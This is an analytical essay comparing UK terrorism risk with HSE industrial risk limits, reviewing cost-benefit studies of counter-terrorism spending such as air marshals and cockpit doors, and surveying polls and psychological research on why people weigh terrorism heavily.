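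"Severe" means that an attack is highly likely within six months. It does not specify where the attack might happen or how many people it might kill, so a foiled bombing of a stadium and a knife attack on one person could both fit the forecast. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, asked everyone to be vigilant "as they go about their daily lives" and to report any concerns to the police. The government is therefore asking most people to carry on as normal even when an attack is highly likely, which is also what CONTEST is meant to make possible.

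Jarvis has his own doubts about the levels. They cover only terrorism, although Iran and other states now encourage violence in Britain. He told MPs in May 2026 that the arrangements had been "overtaken by events". He ordered a review and said he wanted a system that made sense to the public and kept people "alert but not alarmed". That may be difficult when only the top three levels have ever been used. People who hear for years that an attack is likely may stop paying attention, but a more vivid warning could damage the confidence that CONTEST is supposed to protect.

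### Strategies that promise defeat

The United States promises much more than CONTEST does, at least on paper. President Trump signed a new counter-terrorism strategy on 6 May 2026, a week after JTAC raised the British threat level. It commits the government to keeping up the pressure on jihadist groups until they pose no threat to the homeland "because they are destroyed", according to Alhurra's *New U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy Continues Focus on Jihadist Groups*. Black Agenda Report's *We Will Find You and We Will Kill You* (2026) reprints a passage in which Americans are to live "without the fear of terror attacks", whereas CONTEST offers Britons a reduced risk and enough confidence to get on with their lives. Barack Obama was closer to the British position when he said that no one could promise the total defeat of terror, as DVIDS's *Obama Delineates Counterterrorism Policy* reports.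 A promise to destroy al-Qaeda has a clear test, but it doesn't cover people who act alone, and American officials have limited resources too. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (2026) relays reports that the National Counterterrorism Center had had no permanent director since March, and that departures and reassignments had reduced the capacity of the counter-terrorism teams at the FBI and the Justice Department.

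## How large is the remaining risk, and would it pass the tests used for other dangers?

CONTEST sets no limit on deaths from terrorism, but British regulators do set such limits for industry and use them to help decide whether a chemical plant or power station may keep running. Nobody designed those limits for terrorism, but comparing the remaining risk with them gives some idea of how large it is.

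### The limits for industry

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extended the nuclear framework to every industry that HSE regulates. It gives three guideline figures for one person's risk of death in a year:

- **1 in 1,000** is the most that any substantial group of workers should face for a large part of their working lives, apart from fairly exceptional groups.
- **1 in 10,000** is the most that members of the public should face when others impose a risk on them "in the wider interest of society".
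- **1 in a million** is the line below which a risk is broadly acceptable, because people treat risks of that size as trivial in daily life.

Between 1 in a million and the upper limits, operators have to meet the ALARP test, which dates from the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. To weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, or twice that for cancer. At that value, an operator would certainly have to spend £500,000 on a measure likely to save one life, but almost certainly would not have to spend £100 million. The duty to take reasonable precautions continues below 1 in a million, but inspectors do not usually press for further measures.

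HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". About 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in 1999–2000, far below the limit for workers. The public usually objects to a risk long before it nears the limit, and sometimes objects to very small risks. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were endangering their tenants to save the cost of a simple safety check. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although such deaths had been rare.

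HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a single large industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. So British ministers have openly accepted an estimated chance of a disaster killing dozens of people, at least when the danger came from industry.

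### Whether the limits still stand

The three figures are still in use. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a taskforce under John Fingleton, describes the 2001 document as the primary guidance for both HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR says the tolerability of risk is central to its own framework.

The taskforce mainly criticised ALARP. It thought that the nuclear industry and its regulators paid too much attention to "as low as" and too little to "reasonably practicable", so that the test only ever tightened requirements. In one of its examples, the 1 in a million line corresponds to a dose of 0.02 millisieverts, on the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation adds 5 per cent to a person's risk of fatal cancer. ONR uses this dose as its yearly objective for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives 2.7 millisieverts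 a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

The taskforce wanted the government to define tolerable risk for nuclear power, and to treat broadly acceptable risks as already meeting ALARP unless there was a strong reason not to. In March 2026 the energy minister, Michael Shanks (2026), promised an expert panel on how to interpret the framework in the nuclear sector without reducing protection for workers or the public. The panel was due to report by June 2026, and the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. The taskforce adopted a proposal from another law firm, Burges Salmon, to replace the gross disproportion test with plain proportionality. That would weaken the bias towards precaution, but it would not by itself change the three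 figures.

### The British figure

In 2017, by far the worst year since 2005, terrorists killed 36 people in a UK population of about 66 million. The average person's risk of dying in an attack that year was therefore about 1 in 1.8 million, a little over half the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable.

The average over twenty years is far lower, but it depends heavily on the period chosen. From 2006 to 2025 terrorists killed about 50 people in Great Britain, or 2.5 a year. Starting one year earlier doubles the average, because it includes the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people. The count for 2026 is unsettled because in July police rearrested a man suspected of killing the former politician Ann Widdecombe, this time on suspicion of terrorism, according to ABC News' *UK Police rearrest the suspect in Ann Widdecombe killing on terrorism suspicion* (2026).

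Official statistics put road deaths in Great Britain at about 1,600 a year and homicides in England and Wales at between 500 and 600.

| Danger | Deaths a year | Average person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for the public | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| Road accidents | about 1,600 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Homicide | 500–600 | 1 in 110,000 |
| HSE broadly acceptable line | – | 1 in 1 million |
| Terrorism, 2017 | 36 | 1 in 1.8 million |
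| Terrorism, 2005–2024 | about 5 | 1 in 13 million |
| Terrorism, 2006–2025 | about 2.5 | 1 in 25 million |

Britain's roads kill as many people in eleven or twelve days as terrorists killed in the twenty years to 2025. (Many people find this sort of comparison beside the point, for reasons that have more to do with dread and intent than with arithmetic.)

Northern Ireland in the 1970s would have failed the same test. About 200 deaths a year among 1.5 million people is an annual risk of 1 in 7,500, above HSE's limit for the public, and in 1972 the risk was about 1 in 3,000. The average from 1969 to 1999 was about 1 in 14,000, which is within the limit. To meet that limit, Maudling's "acceptable level" would have had to be at most 150 deaths a year, less than a third of the toll in 1972.

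A national average also hides people who face a much higher risk. Terrorists murdered two MPs in the twenty years to 2025, Jo Cox in 2016 and David Amess in 2021. With 650 MPs, that is a risk of about 1 in 6,500 a year, which is inside HSE's limit for workers but three times the rate for construction workers in 1999–2000. Two people died in the attack on the Manchester synagogue in October 2025, in a British Jewish population of under 300,000, so the risk for British Jews that year was roughly 1 in 150,000. These rates are very rough because the numbers of deaths are so small, but they suggest that for some groups the risk from terrorism is above the broadly acceptable region and in the region where ALARP applies in full. That is a good argument for spending more on guarding synagogues than on most other buildings.

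HSE's criterion for disasters is harder to apply because HSE meant it for a single site. Terrorists have killed 50 or more people in Britain once in the past twenty-one years, far more often than HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years. But a country with a thousand chemical plants that each just met that limit would expect such a disaster about every five years. HSE also warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different kinds of risk, such as crushing in a sports stadium.

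### Is the money wasted?

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, an engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, have argued for years that the risk of terrorism in countries like the United States is already low enough to live with, and that much of the spending meant to reduce it is wasteful. In the Mershon Center's *Sky-high spending?*, Mueller puts the chance that a terrorist will kill a given passenger on a flight at 1 in 80 million and says that such a risk does not call for so much spending.

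Stewart and Mueller want governments to treat terrorism like other hazards. A person may sensibly pay a lot to avoid a loss that would ruin her, but a government can absorb large losses and so, in their view, should base its decisions on average losses. American regulators typically approve a safety measure if it costs no more than $1 million to $10 million per life saved. In their 2008 paper, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller reported that the increase in federal homeland security spending since 2001 had cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved. The same money could have saved many more people from other dangers.

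They got this sort of result even though they assumed that terrorist attacks would continue. For aviation, they supposed that without the new security, terrorists would repeat the attacks of 11 September 2001 every ten years, killing an average of 300 Americans a year. Even then, in a country of about 300 million people, the annual risk of death would be 1 in a million, which is HSE's broadly acceptable limit.

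Stewart and Mueller then compared two measures meant to stop hijackers. They assumed that checks before boarding would prevent half of all such attacks, and divided the other half equally among passengers and crew who fight back, hardened cockpit doors, and armed air marshals travelling among the passengers. Each therefore got 16.67 per cent. But marshals can help only when they are on board, which Stewart and Mueller generously put at one flight in ten, so their share fell to 1.67 per cent. The doors cost $40 million a year and saved 50 of the 300 lives, or $800,000 per life. The marshals cost $900 million a year and saved five, or $180 million per life.

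The equal division is a guess, as they acknowledge, but the result does not depend much on it. The doors would pass the $10 million test even if they cut the risk by only 1.33 per cent, and the marshals would fail it even if no other security measure on the plane worked.

### Break-even analysis

Cost per life saved leaves out damage to buildings, businesses and the wider economy, and it requires a guess about how often terrorists will attack. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, dealt with both problems by using break-even analysis. Suppose a measure costs C a year, an attack would cause a loss of L, and the measure cuts that loss by the fraction R, on average. If the chance of an attack in a given year is p, the measure saves p × L × R a year. It pays for itself only if that is more than C, which means that

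p > C / (L × R)

Officials can then ask their intelligence analysts whether an attack is really that likely.

To estimate L, they started with the attacks of 11 September, which cost up to $200 billion. Most of this came from the two planes that hit the World Trade Center, so they took $100 billion as the most damage one plane could cause. They thought a repeat of the Pentagon attack would cost about $10 billion, and settled on $50 billion as a reasonable middle figure.

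Stewart and Mueller estimated R by working through the layers of security in order. Eleven checks before boarding, each with a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hijacker, would together stop 69 per cent of hijackers. Resistance on board and a locked cockpit door bring the total to about 93 per cent. Marshals on one flight in ten would stop a tenth of the remaining 7 per cent, which is less than one percentage point and was rounded up to one.

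| Measure | Cost a year (C) | Reduction (R) | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | 1 in about 200 years |
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 1 in about 200 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |

The row for doors puts Stewart and Mueller's 2008 estimates into the 2013 formula. Secondary barriers are light gates that protect the cockpit while a pilot has the door open, for example to use the toilet. Stewart and Mueller suggested fitting these barriers, doubling the budget for arming pilots, and cutting the budget for marshals by three-quarters. Keeping all the marshals as well would cost another $900 million a year and stop about 0.1 per cent more hijackings.

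The figure of 2.4 attacks a year makes the marshals look less worthwhile than they are, because it counts every attempt that would succeed if there were no security at all, and the other layers would stop most of those. Marshals would stop about one in ten of the hijackers who got past everything else. If only those hijackers count, R is 10 per cent, and the marshals would pay for themselves if there were one such attack every four years or so. That rate is still far too high to be plausible, since nobody has repeated the attacks of 11 September in the quarter-century since.

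The formula can also be applied to British spending. The attacks of 2017 cost up to about £3.6 billion, according to estimates cited by the Home Office. If a year like that came once a decade, the recent extra £140 million for counter-terrorism policing, if needed every year, would have to prevent about 40 per cent of the loss to break even. That target is demanding but perhaps not absurd, and the calculation leaves out any effect the money has on smaller attacks.

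### Deaths that protection prevented

These figures may be low because MI5 and the police are good at stopping attacks. From March 2017 to mid-2023, they stopped 39 late-stage plots, while 14 attacks killed 42 people, an average of three each. If the 39 plots had gone ahead and been equally deadly, about 25 people a year would have died instead of seven. On this rough estimate, the average risk would have been about 1 in 2.7 million a year, which is still broadly acceptable.

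For the risk to reach 1 in a million, the stopped plots would have had to kill about ten people each. That is plausible, since the Manchester Arena bomber killed 22. In July 2026, police arrested 12 people over a suspected far-right threat to an event attended by about 15,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK police foil suspected plot against Islamic gathering*. Counting only late-stage plots also leaves out some people who would have attempted an attack if nobody had been watching.

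So a low death toll cannot show that Britain could do without its counter-terrorism police. But the objection does not undermine the comparison with HSE's limits, because HSE judges a factory with the guards fitted to its machines, and residual risk is likewise what remains when the protection is working. It also does little to weaken break-even analysis, because Stewart and Mueller ask what one measure adds when the others are already in place.

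### Attackers who adapt

Terrorists, unlike tides, may change course in response to a new defence, so some critics conclude that probabilities are unsuitable for assessing terrorism risk. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are less clever than this suggests. They cite research by Michael Kenney, who interviewed officials and intelligence agents and found that Islamist militants in Britain and Spain were poor planners and slow to learn. They also argue that a terrorist's choice of target often seems close to random to anyone trying to predict it.

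This is a reasonable description of many attackers, though one competent group could cause a disaster. Adaptation probably weakens the case for particular defences more than the case against them. If a terrorist who finds one bridge protected goes to the next, protecting the first has saved nobody. Even without this problem, the threat would have to be very high for typical protection of buildings and bridges to be worth the cost, according to *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011). Investigation is different because an arrested plotter cannot attack any target.

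The objection is stronger when a government is considering removing a measure. Attackers might notice, and then the past frequency of attacks would be a poor guide to future risk. Nobody can count the hijackings that air marshals have deterred, so their lack of terrorist arrests does not prove that they are useless. Defences can also create new dangers. Stewart and Mueller pointed out that a hardened cockpit door would protect hijackers who had got inside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, who was not a terrorist, locked his captain out behind such a door and flew the plane into a mountain, killing the other 149 people on board.

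### Very large attacks

Averages are also unreliable when a few events account for so many of the deaths. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, about as many as all international terrorism had killed between 1988 and 2000. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether the attacks were an outlier.

They used the fact that the sizes of terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which larger attacks are rarer but never impossible. Human height does not follow this pattern, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. The share of terrorist attacks that kill at least x people is proportional to x raised to the power of about −1.4, so attacks killing at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than those killing at least 10, and attacks killing at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer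 again.

Clauset and Woodard fitted this curve and some alternatives to the large attacks in a worldwide database. They then calculated the probability that at least one attack as large as 11 September would have happened somewhere since 1968. Their estimates ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, which makes such an attack unlikely but not extraordinary, and another could happen. The range is wide because there are so few very large attacks to fit a curve to, and slightly different curves give very different probabilities for attacks of that size.

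Their estimate, spread over roughly forty years, comes to between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent a year for the whole world. That is too low to justify the air marshals, which would require a probability of about 25 per cent a year in the United States alone. It would not put Britain above HSE's threshold of 1 in a million a year either. In a population of 69 million, that threshold equals 69 deaths a year, so terrorists would have to kill 3,000 people in Britain about every 43 years to reach it.

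A nuclear or biological attack that killed 100,000 people, however, would put Britain above the line even if it happened only once in a thousand years, and governments cannot tell from the historical record whether the true figure is once in a thousand years or once in a million. Clauset and Woodard say that the lack of proven models is especially troublesome for such weapons. A published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), also warns about forecasting from history. Anyone forecasting from the record in 1864 would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next forty years, but assassins killed three. This objection remains valid and supports spending on keeping the worst weapons out of terrorists' hands, but it does little to justify air marshals or barriers outside an ordinary office.

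### Harm beyond the deaths

HSE's individual risk figures cover only deaths, leaving out the injured, the bereaved, and the people who stop going to a synagogue or a concert. Break-even analysis can cover more because L can include any loss that somebody can price. In Stewart and Mueller's estimate for 11 September, deaths account for about $20 billion of the $200 billion loss, and most of the rest is damage to the economy.

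Some harms are very hard to price, such as fear, hostility between communities, or members of parliament being afraid to meet their constituents. Anyone who thinks these matter enough can raise L until almost any measure justifies its cost. If there were an attempt about every forty years, L would have to be about 100 times larger, or $5 trillion, to justify the cost of air marshals. For cheaper measures, raising L could easily change the answer, and the objection seems right in those cases.

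However, much of this wider loss comes from how people and governments react to an attack. A government can reduce that part without preventing any attacks, for example by reopening stations quickly, but its response can also increase it.

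## Do people say they accept the risk, and why does terrorism weigh more than other causes of death?

Most Britons and Americans tell pollsters that they expect more terrorism. This doesn't show that they accept the risk, because many of them also say their governments should be doing more to stop it.

### What people tell pollsters

American pollsters have asked the most direct question, which is whether terrorists "will always find a way to launch major attacks" whatever the government does, or whether the government "can eventually prevent all major attacks if it works hard enough at it". In Gallup's *Americans Expected More Terrorist Attacks Post-Sept. 11* (2002), a survey of about 1,000 adults, 60 per cent chose the first view and 37 per cent the second. CNN's polls repeated the question for years afterwards.

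| Date | Terrorists will always find a way | Government can prevent all major attacks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | 60% | 37% |
| August–September 2006 | 57% | 41% |
| September 2007 | 57% | 40% |
| January 2010 | 60% | 39% |
| September 2011 | 58% | 40% |
| April 2013 | 63% | 32% |
| December 2015 | 45% | 53% |

The answers hardly changed for a decade. People became a little more fatalistic after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. But in December 2015, weeks after massacres in Paris and San Bernardino, a majority said that the government could prevent every major attack. Some of them may have meant this as a criticism of the government. Half the people CNN polled that month had little or no confidence in the Obama administration to protect them, and people who think the government is not trying may well believe that more effort would work.

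CBS News asked whether Americans will always have to live with the threat of terrorism. In its *Poll* (2004), 71 per cent said yes, and 25 per cent thought the country could eliminate the threat. The share saying yes rose to 79 per cent in its *Poll* (2005) and to 83 per cent in August 2011, according to *Most say U.S. will always face terrorism threat* (Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, 2011).

In that 2011 poll, however, 48 per cent said that the government had not done enough to prevent another attack. Since 83 and 48 add up to 131, at least 31 per cent of Americans held both views. The overlap was larger in 2005, when the federal government was considering letting passengers carry scissors and small knives onto planes again. That year, 79 per cent opposed allowing items like scissors and razor blades, so at least 58 per cent thought both that the threat was permanent and that the government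 should not relax even this precaution.

In Britain, YouGov asks whether further attacks are likely, which measures expectation more than acceptance of the risk. YouGov's *Where the Conservatives were generally seen to be handling terrorism well* (2025) reports that 74 per cent thought further attacks likely in June 2025, about the same as in 2010. *Nine in ten Brits think further terror attacks are likely* (Smith, 2017) puts the figure at 92 per cent just after the London bombings of July 2005 and 90 per cent after the Westminster attack of March 2017. In 2025 only 12 per cent saw a high chance that an attack would kill or hurt them or their loved ones, though even that is many more than recent death tolls would justify.

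HSE's idea of a tolerable risk requires people to have confidence in those in charge, and for some years Britons came fairly close to that. Just after the Westminster attack, most thought the government was handling terrorism effectively, even though nine in ten expected more terrorism. The Home Office polls the public every two months, partly to find out whether CONTEST is meeting its aim. In its *Annex C* (2023), 67 per cent were confident in the government's ability to protect the country, and 53 per cent said the threat had never stopped them from doing something or going somewhere in the previous six months.

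People can have confidence in a government and still want it to do more. YouGov's *Perceived threat of terrorism in Britain has tripled* reported that in 2016, 43 per cent of Britons thought the government should be doing more to combat extremism, while only 32 per cent thought it was doing as much as anyone could reasonably expect. The second answer is roughly what a regulator means by ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), so about a third of the public thought the government met that standard. Opinion has since become less favourable, and by June 2025, a year after the Southport stabbings, the country was almost evenly divided over how the government was handling terrorism.

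American confidence is lower still, but it seems to depend heavily on who is president. Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026) found that 55 per cent of adults were confident in the government's ability to protect them from terrorism, matching the lowest figure on record. Among Republicans the figure was 78 per cent, and among Democrats it was 29 per cent. In 2021, under Joe Biden, 41 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats were confident. Confidence can also fall after events unrelated to terrorism. In the week after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's protection against terrorism rose from 26 to 40 per cent.

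### Expecting an attack and forgiving one

People who tell pollsters that terrorists will always find a way are talking about attacks in general. After an attack, they hear about a particular man, whom a neighbour may have reported and MI5 may have stopped watching. They can consistently believe that some attacks are bound to succeed and that this one should have been prevented. Similarly, a patient's family may know that one operation in a hundred goes wrong and still sue the surgeon who left a swab inside. People also answer the poll before the attack, when nobody knows which warning signs will matter, and become angry afterwards, when those signs seem obvious.

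The questions also don't mention what people would have to give up for protection. Everybody would prefer fewer attacks if they had to give up nothing, so asking about a measure people might dislike is more informative. In the 2011 poll, Dutton and colleagues found that only 26 per cent of Americans wanted the government to monitor ordinary people's phone calls, down from 45 per cent after the attacks of 2001. About half thought the government had struck the right balance between fighting terrorism and protecting civil liberties.

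This is better evidence of tolerance than people agreeing that the threat is permanent, because they turned down a measure that might have made them safer. It also supports the claim by Parker, the former head of MI5, that people would not want to live under constant monitoring. But the poll was taken ten years after the last very large attack, and it did not ask people how many deaths they would accept in exchange for private phone calls.

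### Does experience make people calmer?

In 1978, 60 per cent of Americans called the threat of terrorism very serious, compared with 30 per cent of Britons, according to the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Yet the British had much more experience of terrorism, which killed 88 people in the United Kingdom that year. Mueller and Stewart, in a paper for the Cato Institute, quote a figure of 72 deaths in the United States for the whole of the 1970s.

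One explanation is that people get used to a danger. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists familiarity among the things that reduce fear. It gives the example of mad cow disease, which 85 per cent of Germans called a serious threat to public health when it first appeared in a handful of German cows in 2000. Goodin's figures fit this explanation, but most Britons may instead have been calm because they lived a long way from Northern Ireland, where most of the killing was.

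Americans' worry about terrorism has changed little since the end of 2001. On the night of 11 September 2001, 58 per cent said they were worried that they or a relative might become a victim. The figure fell to about 40 per cent by the end of that year and stayed near that level; in August 2026 it was 37 per cent. By contrast, it fell from 42 per cent to 24 per cent in the five years after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, even though that attack killed 168 people.

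Mueller and Stewart think the difference is that Americans see Islamist terrorism as a hidden conspiracy directed from abroad, whereas the Oklahoma City bomber was an American. They compare the fear of Islamist terrorism with the fear of domestic communists during the Cold War. In 1954 about 40 per cent of Americans thought domestic communists were a great danger, and 30 per cent still thought so in the mid-1970s, when the press had stopped writing about them.

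Recent polls weaken the explanation that Americans stay worried about terrorism because they fear a foreign conspiracy. In August 2026, 33 per cent of Americans named domestic terrorism as the biggest threat to the average person's safety, and 20 per cent named foreign terrorism, according to The Standard's *25 years after 911 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026). In 2013, more people named foreign terrorism than domestic. If the explanation were right, worry should have fallen as attention shifted to domestic terrorism, but it has hardly changed.

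### How Americans rank 100 dangers

The American government spends over $100 billion a year fighting terrorism, which kills about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances do (Friedman 2018). Many scholars think voters want this spending because they overestimate the danger. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether voters do overestimate it.

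He surveyed 3,000 American adults about 100 risks to life. These included all 69 that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, and rarer or more speculative ones such as war, asteroids and artificial intelligence. Each person saw 60 random pairs of risks. For some pairs they said which risk had killed more Americans in the past year, and for others which was more unfair to its victims, which the government had more responsibility to reduce, or which it should spend more money on. A risk's score on each question is the share of its pairs in which people chose it.

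The method forces people to choose. In an ordinary survey, someone can call every danger a top priority.

People knew a good deal about what kills Americans. They picked the deadlier risk 72 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their ranking and the real one was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. But their knowledge had little to do with how they wanted the government to spend money. The table shows how five of the 100 risks ranked on some of the questions.

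| Risk | Spending priority | Deaths, as people saw them | Unfairness to victims | Government's responsibility | Likely to get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 | 14 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Homicide | 15 | 9 | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| Car accidents | 48 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 34 |
| Bicycle accidents | 96 | 54 | 92 | 93 | 92 |

People thought terrorism and bicycle accidents killed similar numbers, and put one near the top of the list for public money and the other near the bottom. Only child abuse seemed more unfair to its victims than terrorism, and only nuclear war seemed more clearly the government's job to prevent. (Artificial intelligence came 88th for spending and 97th for the harm it might do in a disastrous year, but this was several years before ChatGPT.)

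Friedman then estimated how much each judgment contributed to spending priorities, holding the others constant. A risk that scored 0.1 higher on unfairness scored about 0.041 higher on priority. The corresponding increases were 0.034 for government responsibility and only 0.011 for perceived harm. Perceived harm alone accounted for a third of the variation in priorities, and adding unfairness and responsibility raised this to 83 per cent. The pattern was similar among Republicans and Democrats, and among people with and without degrees.

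People ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, but its true rank was 70th or lower, because 69 of the risks killed at least 1,000 Americans and terrorism killed far fewer. Correcting this mistake would probably change its priority little. Friedman's figures imply that if people had given terrorism a harm score of 0.20 instead of 0.48, its priority score would have fallen from 0.80 to about 0.77, and it would have come fifth instead of third.

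That calculation assumes that the judgments cause the priorities, which a survey like this cannot establish. Friedman acknowledges that people may decide what they want first and then call it fair. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a smaller survey of 122 risk experts and 150 other people, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther found instead that worry largely explained how much action people wanted, and that worry depended largely on how probable they thought the harm was. Friedman asked about worry too, but it explained little more about people's priorities once he accounted for unfairness and responsibility. His survey was much larger and covered many more dangers, so it probably deserves more weight in explaining why people rank one danger above another. It is less useful for explaining why some people worry more than others about dangers in general.

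### Errors that could explain the extra weight

Psychologists have described several ways people may give a danger like terrorism too much weight. Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what Slovic later called dread risk, the tendency to fear a danger more when people cannot control it, did not choose it and might die from it in large numbers at once. In *Rating the Risks*, they asked experts and members of the public to rate 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths. They ranked nuclear power 20th, while members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it first.

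The public did not think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year. But almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. Those numbers were far too pessimistic for a single year. Giving disasters extra weight is not in itself a mistake, though, and HSE does so through a separate criterion.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that strong emotions make people ignore probability, which he calls probability neglect. He compares terrorists to casinos and lotteries, which encourage customers to picture winning and forget the odds. In a 2001 experiment that illustrates this neglect, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary penalty. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.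 To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical person would pay $7 at 1 per cent and only $10 at 99 per cent, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

Mueller and Stewart found that Americans worry about terrorism roughly as much as they worry about violent crime. Yet an American's yearly chance of dying in a homicide is about 1 in 20,000, while the yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack, averaged over half a century, is about 1 in 4 million.

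Friedman's survey is weaker evidence against Sunstein's theory of probability neglect than he suggests. He treats it as a theory about people getting the numbers wrong, and his respondents mostly got them right. But the people in the shock experiment also knew the numbers, because the experimenters had told them, and they didn't use them much. Friedman's respondents didn't make much use of their knowledge of what kills Americans either. The better evidence against the theory is that the same respondents put cancer and heart disease at the top of their list, so they were paying attention to large numbers of deaths at least some of the time.

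A third possible error is to prefer eliminating one risk completely, even when another choice would save more lives. In a study published in 1993, Jonathan Baron and colleagues described two hazardous waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two clean-up plans would each prevent six cases. A third would prevent five, including all the cases at the site causing four. Although the third plan would prevent the fewest cases, 42 per cent of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

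Most people answered correctly, so this preference is far from universal. But it suggests why a government might find it easier to win support for a measure that makes one airport or public building completely safe than for one that makes every place slightly safer. The mistake does more harm with terrorism than with waste, because attackers can switch targets.

### Reasons to give terrorism extra weight

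Other people think terrorism deserves more weight than its death toll suggests. Terrorists intend to kill, and most people regard murder as worse than a fatal accident. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, Friedman found that they tended to call a risk unfair when somebody had inflicted it deliberately, when the victims had no control over it, or when it caused great suffering. Visitors to a Christmas market, for example, have not chosen to take a risk in the way that motorcyclists have.

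Whether a harm was intended also affects how large people think it is. In 2013 the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske told people about a town whose river had dried up, and showed them the cost of each piece of damage, which added up to $2,862. People who thought a drought was the cause estimated the total at about $2,750 on average, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water estimated it at about $5,100. Perhaps the same thing happened when Friedman's respondents ranked terrorism at least 19 places too high by number of deaths. People can be right to condemn intentional harm more strongly and still be wrong about how large it is.

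A terrorist attack can also threaten many more people than it injures. When a man attacks a synagogue because the people inside are Jewish, Jews in other cities have reason to think that he would have attacked them too. A fatal accident, such as a falling tree, doesn't threaten other people in this way. Friedman's survey provides some evidence that people give more weight to a danger directed at their own group. White respondents ranked killings by the police 58th on their list of priorities, while non-white respondents ranked them sixth.

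People also fear that a small amount of terrorism will grow into a large amount. Friedman's respondents thought terrorism more likely to get worse than any of the other 99 risks. They were probably too pessimistic, given how rare very large attacks have been since 2001, but the concern is reasonable. Last year's deaths are a good guide to next year's for drowning in baths but not for terrorism, because one group with a biological weapon could kill more people than all earlier groups combined.

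The last argument is that a government forbids its citizens to take up arms against their enemies and promises to protect them in return, so it seems to have failed in a more basic duty when a terrorist kills somebody than when a heart attack does. This is a good argument for giving weight to violence in general, but it applies equally to murder, which is also intentional and which the state has just as much duty to prevent. Yet Friedman's respondents ranked homicide 15th, twelve places below terrorism, even though they believed homicide killed far more people. The gap must come from something that ordinary murder lacks, such as the attack on a whole group or the danger of escalation.

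In a study published in 2009, the economist Kip Viscusi asked a national sample of Americans to choose between preventing deaths from terrorism, traffic accidents and natural disasters. They valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural disaster death, and about as highly as preventing a traffic death. Even if American regulators doubled the $10 million they typically allow per life saved to reflect this modest premium, air marshals would still cost nine times the limit.

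People's considered values seem to justify spending somewhat more to prevent a death from terrorism than most other deaths, but not nearly as much as the most expensive measures cost. A defense of those measures would have to rely on the damage an attack does beyond the deaths, or on the small chance of a catastrophe. Otherwise, the errors probably explain part of the support for them. People's answers may also differ because Viscusi's respondents compared numbers of deaths, while Friedman's compared whole problems without being given numbers.

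### Why people object to an open price

People may be angry with an official who names a reasonable amount to spend, even if they agree with the amount. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that people react quite differently to two kinds of choice. A taboo trade-off sets something sacred, such as a life, against money, while a tragic trade-off sets one sacred thing against another, such as one life against another.

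In an experiment that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator. In one version, he could pay $1 million for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. In another, he had to choose which of two sick boys to save. Some people read that he had found the decision easy, and others that he had thought about it for a long time.

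People thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose which of two children to save, but worse of him for taking his time when he had to choose between a child and money. They thought worse of him even if he saved the child, because they objected to his needing to think about it.

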